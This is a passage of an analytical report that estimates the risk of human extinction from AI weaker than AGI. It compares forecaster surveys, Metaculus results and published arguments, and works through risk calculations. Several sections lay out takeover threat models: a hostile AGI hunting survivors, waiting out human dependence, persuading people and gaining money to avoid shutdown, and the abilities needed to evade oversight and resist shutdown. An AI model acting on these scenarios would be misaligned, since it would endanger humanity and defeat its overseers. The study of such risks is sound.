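Group medians may not satisfy the formula, even if every member's answers do. Suppose three forecasters all think that AI can't cause extinction without AGI. They put the chance of AGI at 10%, 20% and 80%, and the risk of extinction if it arrives at 1%, 10% and 2%. Their overall risks are then 0.1%, 2% and 1.6%. The three medians are 20%, 2% and 1.6%, from which the formula gives a 1.5% risk without AGI, although all three forecasters put it at zero. A reliable figure would require each person's own answers or a direct question about the risk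 without AGI.

### Estimates by cause

AI short of AGI would probably kill people through weapons or disease, so forecasts for other causes of extinction provide a check. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the risk from each cause over about a century. Hadshar compares Ord's estimates with the superforecasters'.

| Cause | Superforecasters: more than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
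|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 16.67% |

Neither set of estimates has a separate entry for AI weaker than AGI. Ord's 10% is for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests. A pandemic designed with a narrow AI tool would presumably count under engineered pathogens. In the tournament, it could also count under AI, depending on how a forecaster understood "cause".

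Ord and the superforecasters nearly agree about nuclear weapons, but his figure for engineered pathogens is 330 times theirs. His estimate covers a broader category and twenty more years, which can explain only part of that gap. If AI were responsible for a tenth of the risk from these two causes, it would contribute an extinction risk of about 0.008% by the superforecasters' figures and 0.34% by Ord's. The superforecasters answered the pathogen question only once, in the later survey, because the institute's funders worried that discussing it in the tournament might spread dangerous information.

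The superforecasters' estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens add up to a 0.084% risk of extinction by 2100, or about 0.001% a year. AI would have to account for all of that risk to match the hazard in the worked example. Superforecasters who accept these estimates should therefore put the hazard from weaker AI lower, unless they expect it to kill people in some other way.

### The 2026 survey of major AI risks

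The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI risks again in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers about AI catastrophes, smaller disasters, cybercrime, democratic decline and government limits on releasing models. The threshold for a catastrophe was again the death of more than 10% of humanity, not extinction.

The panel answered several questions under different scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. With slow progress, the median expert gave AI a 0.08% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

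The 2% could include risk from AGI, because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030, and a world with slow progress until then could still build AGI in 2045. The 0.08% is the closest thing to a forecast of catastrophe from weaker AI alone, because AI that is merely an assistant in 2030 can't be AGI. But that forecast covers only about four and a half years.

To estimate the risk of extinction from that figure, we have to guess what fraction of such catastrophes would kill everyone. The tournament's superforecasters thought extinction was about 2% as likely as a catastrophe for nuclear weapons, about 1% as likely for engineered pathogens, and 18% as likely for AI. The first two ratios seem more suitable here, since they concern the weapons that people would probably use with weaker AI, whereas the third includes systems that might hunt down survivors. A 0.08% risk over four and a half years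 is about 0.018% a year. The lower ratios give an extinction hazard of 0.0002–0.0003% a year, about a quarter of the one in the worked example. The 18% ratio gives about 0.003%, three times the example. This calculation combines answers that different people gave four years apart, so it shows only that the example's hazard isn't wildly different from what forecasters' answers imply.

Experts attributed about 30% of this century's total catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is slow, and 67% if it is rapid. Those who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming part of almost every route to catastrophe. Others thought the main dangers outside AI were substantial even without it. They may have disagreed partly about whether to count every catastrophe involving AI or only the risk that AI adds.

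The panel thought smaller disasters were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters mostly expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. Some thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

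Estimates for AI "catastrophe" that are much higher than those for extinction usually depend on a lower threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the same study, explains that a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion or intangible harm to civilisation, so a cyberattack that caused losses that large would count even if nobody died.

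### Forecasting platforms and small groups

By November 2025, about 1,700 people had answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, and their combined forecast was 1%. For *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), the combined forecast of 142 people was 2%. If AGI had an 80% chance of arriving early enough for those five years to end before 2100, extinction within them would have a probability of 1.6%, more than the 1% for all causes. Subtracting 1.6% from 1% would give a negative probability of extinction without AGI.

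Different people answered the two questions, and the site rounds both results to whole percentages, so the contradiction doesn't mean that any individual was inconsistent. But it does mean that these figures can't be used to estimate a small remainder. On another Metaculus question, 71 people forecast when the last human would die if an AI catastrophe caused extinction before 2300. Their median answer was 2046. Such an early date fits a danger that arrives with AGI better than one that builds up over centuries without it.

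Metaculus users estimate that if the population falls below 400 million by 2100, there is a 22% chance that extinction follows within 20 years. That seems high given so many survivors, but whatever killed 95% of humanity might still be killing people.

In November 2020, members of the online forum LessWrong estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe before AGI. Their question is the closest in wording to this report's and defines AGI similarly. About 100 forecasts combined to give roughly 12%, though one participant gave 1%. The question covered catastrophes from any cause, including a nuclear war unrelated to AI, and it counted a permanent collapse with many survivors as well as extinction. If AI caused a tenth of these catastrophes, and a tenth of those were extinctions, the probability would be 0.12%. Both fractions are guesses, and the forum attracts people who already worry about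 such risks.

Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, asked how likely AI was to kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten. Six answers ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster gave a 40% chance of superintelligence in that time, and put the chance of such a disaster at 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it did not. Together these imply a 40% chance of disaster, of which 12 percentage points come from worlds without superintelligence. This is a rare example of a forecaster estimating both cases. But a million deaths is far from extinction, and a world without superintelligence could still have AGI. This forecaster's 20% over ten years is about 2.2% a year, so only 1 in 2,200 of these disasters would have to kill everyone to produce the hazard in the worked example.

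### How reliable such small probabilities are

One way to test the tournament participants' judgement is to check their shorter-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, across four AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, while experts gave 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

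This mistake could bias a forecast of the risk without AGI in either direction, since faster progress means both AGI and dangerous weaker systems arrive sooner. The test also can't show whose extinction forecast is better. Participants who did well on the resolved questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, and individual forecasters did not beat simple formulas based on no change or a continuation of the existing trend.

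Later forecasts of AI progress have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found most median forecasts close to the results. The exception was a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

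For 2100, the tournament could reward participants only for predicting what others believed. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave a median risk of 0.088% that AI would cause human extinction, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Predicting others' beliefs well may be a sign of good judgement, but it may also reflect how well superforecasters know one another, since their advantage came from predicting each other's answers. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters, so those who stayed may not have been typical. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that both groups might be wrong, but that their figures give people a starting point for discussing where they disagree.

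Forecasters who give very small estimates also have to allow for mistakes in their reasoning. Suppose someone calculates a one-in-a-million risk from AI short of AGI, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the calculation misses something important, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.01%, a hundred times the calculated figure. Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 21% chance that something missing from their list of dangers would kill more than a million people in a single year, almost as high as their 23% for war.

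Humanity's survival until 2100 would hardly help anyone choose between the tournament's two groups. The superforecasters put the probability of survival at 99.62% and the experts put it at 97%, so someone who began with equal confidence in both groups should then favour the superforecasters by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

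## How these cases compare with extinction through AGI

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament at least tripled their estimates of extinction risk when they had to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. An AGI that turned against humanity could itself have both the motive and the means to cause extinction, whereas in the other cases these come from people, governments or bad luck. The table compares extinction through AGI with four cases from earlier sections.

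| Case | Who supplies the intent | Who controls the means | What happens to survivors | Whether people can stop it midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | A state or small group, or nobody if a pathogen escapes | The makers until release, then nobody | Isolated communities may escape, and usually nobody goes after them | Partly: closed borders and vaccines save some people, but nobody can undo the release |
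| Nuclear war | Governments, which don't want extinction | Governments and their commanders | They face cold and famine until the soot falls out, mostly within a decade | Yes, between strikes, but nobody can remove the soot |
| Potent greenhouse gases | A group that wants extinction | Whoever runs the factories | They run out of habitable places if the release is large enough | Yes, during years of production; afterwards only by cooling the planet |
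| Gradual collapse | Nobody | Many institutions, with none in charge | They live on in smaller numbers, exposed to later dangers | Yes, at many points, if people see the need |
| Hostile AGI | The AGI | The AGI, once it has taken control | The AGI could search for them for as long as it keeps running | Perhaps before it takes control, probably not afterwards |

### What happens to the survivors

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who claims that humanity would go extinct has to explain why no group of people anywhere could survive and adapt, and that even an unprecedented global disaster isn't enough to explain this. Most of the non-AGI cases lack such an explanation, whereas a hostile AGI provides a simple one, because it could keep looking for survivors after the first disaster.

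Suppose a catastrophe leaves 200 isolated communities, and a pursuer finds and destroys 5% of those remaining each year. After 20 years, about 70 are left. After 200 years, the chance that even one is left is below 1%. A pursuer can therefore cause extinction without being especially good at finding people, but only if it keeps operating for long enough.

People who commit mass killings seldom stay in power for long. The Khmer Rouge killed at least 1.5 million of Cambodia's roughly 8 million people in less than four years, and lost power when Vietnam invaded in 1979. Nobody could invade to stop a worldwide campaign, but its leaders would still need food, fuel and loyal staff while destroying the economy that supplied these. AI weaker than AGI wouldn't solve this problem, since it also needs people to repair it and supply its power.

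Greenhouse gases and mirror bacteria are the main exceptions. Both could keep killing people after everyone responsible had died, without anything having to hunt down survivors. In this respect they resemble a hostile AGI more than a war, and they are probably the most serious non-AGI risks of literal extinction.

An AGI that had taken control might also leave some people alone, since a few thousand people in a forest would be no threat to it. Cappelen and colleagues describe worlds in which AI keeps humanity in something like a wildlife refuge, or in which people escape to other planets. But an AGI could also kill the remaining people without meaning to. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger point out that people need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, liquid water and complex food, whereas machines can work under the sea and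 on Mars. An AI that changed the planet for its own purposes, without regard for these limits, would probably exceed one of them eventually.

Critch and Krueger call this the human fragility argument, and compare the result with picking a planet at random, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable. The comparison seems too pessimistic, because an AGI would start from a habitable Earth and its developers would have made at least some effort to make it behave well. Critch and Krueger accept that such effort lowers the risk, but don't say by how much. Their argument does show that a hostile AGI could kill the last survivors either by targeting them or by making Earth uninhabitable, and that it could do the second without caring whether they exist.

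### Stopping the process midway

Swoboda and colleagues examine an argument that humanity would have several chances to stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Steven Pinker's version is "don't build one." Blake Richards and others add that such a system would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, so killing people before then would amount to suicide. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

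Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later chances are worth much, because a superintelligence could, for example, make money in financial markets and persuade people to give it what it needed. This argument is weaker for an AGI that is only as capable as a person, because money and persuasion don't quickly produce a chip industry that runs itself. But the AGI could wait. Companies already want to automate factories and power stations for commercial reasons, so people might remove the AGI's dependence on them without noticing that they had passed a checkpoint. Cappelen and colleagues also discuss "supernumerosity", in which millions of human-level systems run much of the economy and operate weapons. Turning all of them off could be very hard even if none was smarter than a person.

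Pinker's advice not to build dangerous AI comes too late for weaker systems, which already exist, and switching off a model that designs pathogens does not stop one that somebody has already released. But the people using the model are ordinary criminals or officials, whom others can arrest, bribe or overthrow. They can also change their minds, and the more helpers they have, the more likely it is that someone will.

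### Where dangerous AI becomes AGI

Critch and Krueger's case that AI wouldn't have to be general to cause extinction begins with effects instead of abilities. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. They list three abilities that might be enough:

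- technological autonomy, meaning that a system does research and engineering better than all the world's top experts together
- replication speed, meaning that it copies itself and uses up physical resources faster than people can respond
- social acumen, meaning that it manipulates nations into giving up control of their resources

They illustrate the second with a virus that kills a large animal. The virus can do this without being more intelligent than the animal because it only has to solve one specialised problem, getting past the immune system.

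A sceptic can answer that a system able to finish the task alone would already be AGI. This is clearly right about technological autonomy, because a system that outdid every scientist and engineer would already do some of the hardest economically relevant work and could presumably build whatever it needed to do the rest.

The case for replication is better, but software can copy itself more easily than physical machines can. In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer, only 376 bytes long, infected tens of thousands of machines, most of them within ten minutes. It had no intelligence, and it copied itself only onto computers that people had already built. A machine that consumed the Earth's resources would have to mine and refine materials and manufacture its own parts. A biological virus avoids that work by using its host cell's machinery. The closest equivalent would be an AI that used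 human factories, but it would lose the use of them if it killed the workers.

Critch and Krueger's example of social acumen is the Holocaust, which they say one man's speeches and writings did much to bring about. An AI could perhaps learn to persuade people this well while remaining poor at most other tasks. But Hitler also had a party, an army and millions of supporters with aims of their own, and his regime lasted only twelve years. A persuasive AI would also depend on its followers, and it would have to convince them to take part in their own extinction.

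The sceptic's claim therefore holds for any method that needs the AI to keep acting until the last person is dead, but not for one where the AI only has to start a process that finishes by itself. A narrow system that designed a mirror bacterium, or ran a chemical plant for people who wanted extinction, wouldn't have to hunt for survivors or keep the power running. It would, however, need somebody to give it the task and the laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people can do severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy, and can lose control of limited systems if they deploy them widely enough.

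Current systems seem far from being able to act alone. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that they could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. A system might acquire all five abilities and still fall short of AGI, which would have to match people at almost all work. Such a system would be strange, though, and probably close to AGI, because today's models also lack the long-term planning that many ordinary jobs require.

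The line blurs further if many systems work together. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general, whose skills complement one another. A company works the same way when it builds an airliner, which no single employee could do. AGI might then arrive without anyone announcing it, and a regulator who tested each agent separately would find none that crossed the threshold for AGI. Critch and Krueger give an example of a dangerous system that no single group builds on its own. One group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another publishes an algorithm that the system finds and uses.

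Groups of narrow systems can also go wrong without becoming general. In May 2010, trading algorithms owned by competing firms helped drive American share prices down by about 9% in less than an hour, although none of the owners wanted a crash. Prices began to recover after one futures market automatically paused trading for five seconds. The crash was easy to stop because the market had an operator with the power to halt trading, but nobody would have that power over a similar chain of reactions between rival armies.

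Classifying these borderline cases differently could change the estimate more than any evidence about them. The tournament's AI experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100. If a tenth of that risk came from systems that only some definitions count as AGI, the choice of definition would determine whether 0.3 percentage points counted as extinction without AGI. That is more than four times the total in the worked example.

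### A calculation with four layers

Cappelen and colleagues offer a way to calculate the probability that AI destroys humanity over the next few thousand years. Their method considers four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive. The first two are the technical plateau and the ban described earlier. The third is alignment, in which powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. The fourth is oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would lead it to destroy humanity.

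If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed, all four fail with a probability of

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

The layers don't have to be independent, because each layer's probability already assumes that the earlier ones failed. The resulting risk is very sensitive to these probabilities. It is 0.01% if each layer has a 90% chance of working, about 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 21.6% if the chances are 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in turn. Cappelen and colleagues consider 0.01% unreasonably optimistic and think the risk is at least about 5%. For the risk to be below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work.

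Like the ten-step estimate for AGI, this calculation depends on how finely one divides the problem. A fifth layer at 50% would halve the result to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for "other survival stories" but leave readers to add them.

The 6.25% can't be split into a part with AGI and a part without. The first layer, a technical plateau, by definition also rules out catastrophic misuse, so it would have failed if AI stalled below AGI but could still design a pathogen that killed everyone. Unless a ban removed the design model, survival would then depend on alignment and oversight, which hardly fit this case. The model has no plan to destroy humanity that anyone could detect, and the goals that matter are its user's.

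Cappelen and colleagues mention in a footnote that if a fairly weak system gave a little extra help to an already powerful terrorist group, one could say that something other than AI had destroyed humanity. The calculation would then exclude that case. The 6.25% also covers more than extinction, since they count a drastically smaller population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of human autonomy, as humanity not surviving.

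A rough correction shows how much risk the definition of a plateau could leave out. If a plateau meant only that nobody ever builds AGI, and the first two layers kept their 50% chances, AGI would never exist in 75% of cases. The worked example's hazard of 0.001% a year adds up to about 3% over 3,000 years, so those cases would contribute an extinction risk of 2.2%, about a third as large as the 6.25%. If the chance of a permanent stop were instead 5%, as in the worked example, the contribution would be only 0.15%.

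### Whether humanity would be safer without AGI

Never building AGI would remove one danger but leave people to face the others without its help. Critch and Krueger note that safe and powerful AI could automate many kinds of protection against other catastrophes, and Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point. In a pandemic, AGI might design a vaccine in days and, with capable robots, keep factories running while staff were ill or in hiding. This ability to carry on without people makes a hostile AGI so dangerous, but it would be very valuable in a friendly one. AGI might also help prevent war by helping states check that their rivals were keeping to a treaty, although the race to build it could itself start a war.

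The risk from asteroids adds little to the case for building AGI. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, so the yearly risk is about a thousandth of the hazard in the worked example. People can also do much of the work of preventing impacts without AGI. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened the time it takes to orbit a larger one by about half an hour.

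The best argument for building AGI is that the other dangers never stop. Let *b* be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except AGI, *f* the share of that risk that AGI would remove, and *R* the one-off risk that AGI itself kills everyone. As long as these risks are small, the number of years before AGI has prevented as much risk as it created is about

T = R / (f · b)

The superforecasters put extinction risk at about 1% if AGI arrives, and their figures for nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens give a *b* of about 0.001% a year. If AGI halved *b*, it would take 2,000 years to offset that 1% risk. Ord's figures, which aren't limited to extinction, are much higher, at 10% and 0.034% a year, and give roughly 600 years.

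On both sets of figures, humanity is safer without AGI over the next century or two. People who give equal weight to those living thousands of years from now could still conclude that building AGI is safer, particularly if they expect weapons to become easier to make. If *b* rose tenfold, the 2,000 years would shrink to 200.

The calculation favors AGI by treating its danger as a single event. Cappelen and colleagues think the danger would persist, because every safety method depends at some point on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks accumulate over thousands of years. They also expect developers to respond to each period of safety by making their systems more powerful, so that protection is sometimes inadequate. In the superforecasters' case, AGI removes a 0.0005% annual risk of extinction. If it also added a lasting risk of the same size,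 it would never make up for the original 1% risk.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) takes this worry further, arguing that if general intelligence tends to destroy the species that have it, because they can change their surroundings faster than they can predict the results, then even a well-aligned AGI would add to the danger. The argument depends mostly on that premise, but humanity is the only example of a species with the technology to destroy itself, and it still exists. The argument also assumes that the ability to predict consequences will fall short, but an AGI might be better at this than people are.

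Opponents of AGI make the more practical argument that people could get most of the protection from weaker systems. Critch and Krueger ask why anyone would risk building prepotent AI when they could build highly beneficial AI that people can still stop. Specialised models can already help to design medicines, and computers can search for asteroids without general intelligence. But a model good enough to design a vaccine against a new pathogen may also be good enough to help design the pathogen. A world that relied on such tools for centuries would keep the hazard that non-AGI AI creates, and its safety would depend on defenders continuing to use them better than attackers.

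Most people who want to stop AGI now are not asking for a permanent ban, and a delay is much easier to justify. On the same assumptions, waiting fifty years would add about 0.025 percentage points to the risk of extinction with the superforecasters' figures and 0.85 with Ord's. The delay would be worth it if the extra research cut the danger from AGI from 1% to 0.97% in the first case, or from 10% to 9.1% in the second. Survival alone would justify giving up AGI forever only if no amount of research could make AGI less dangerous than the risks it would remove.
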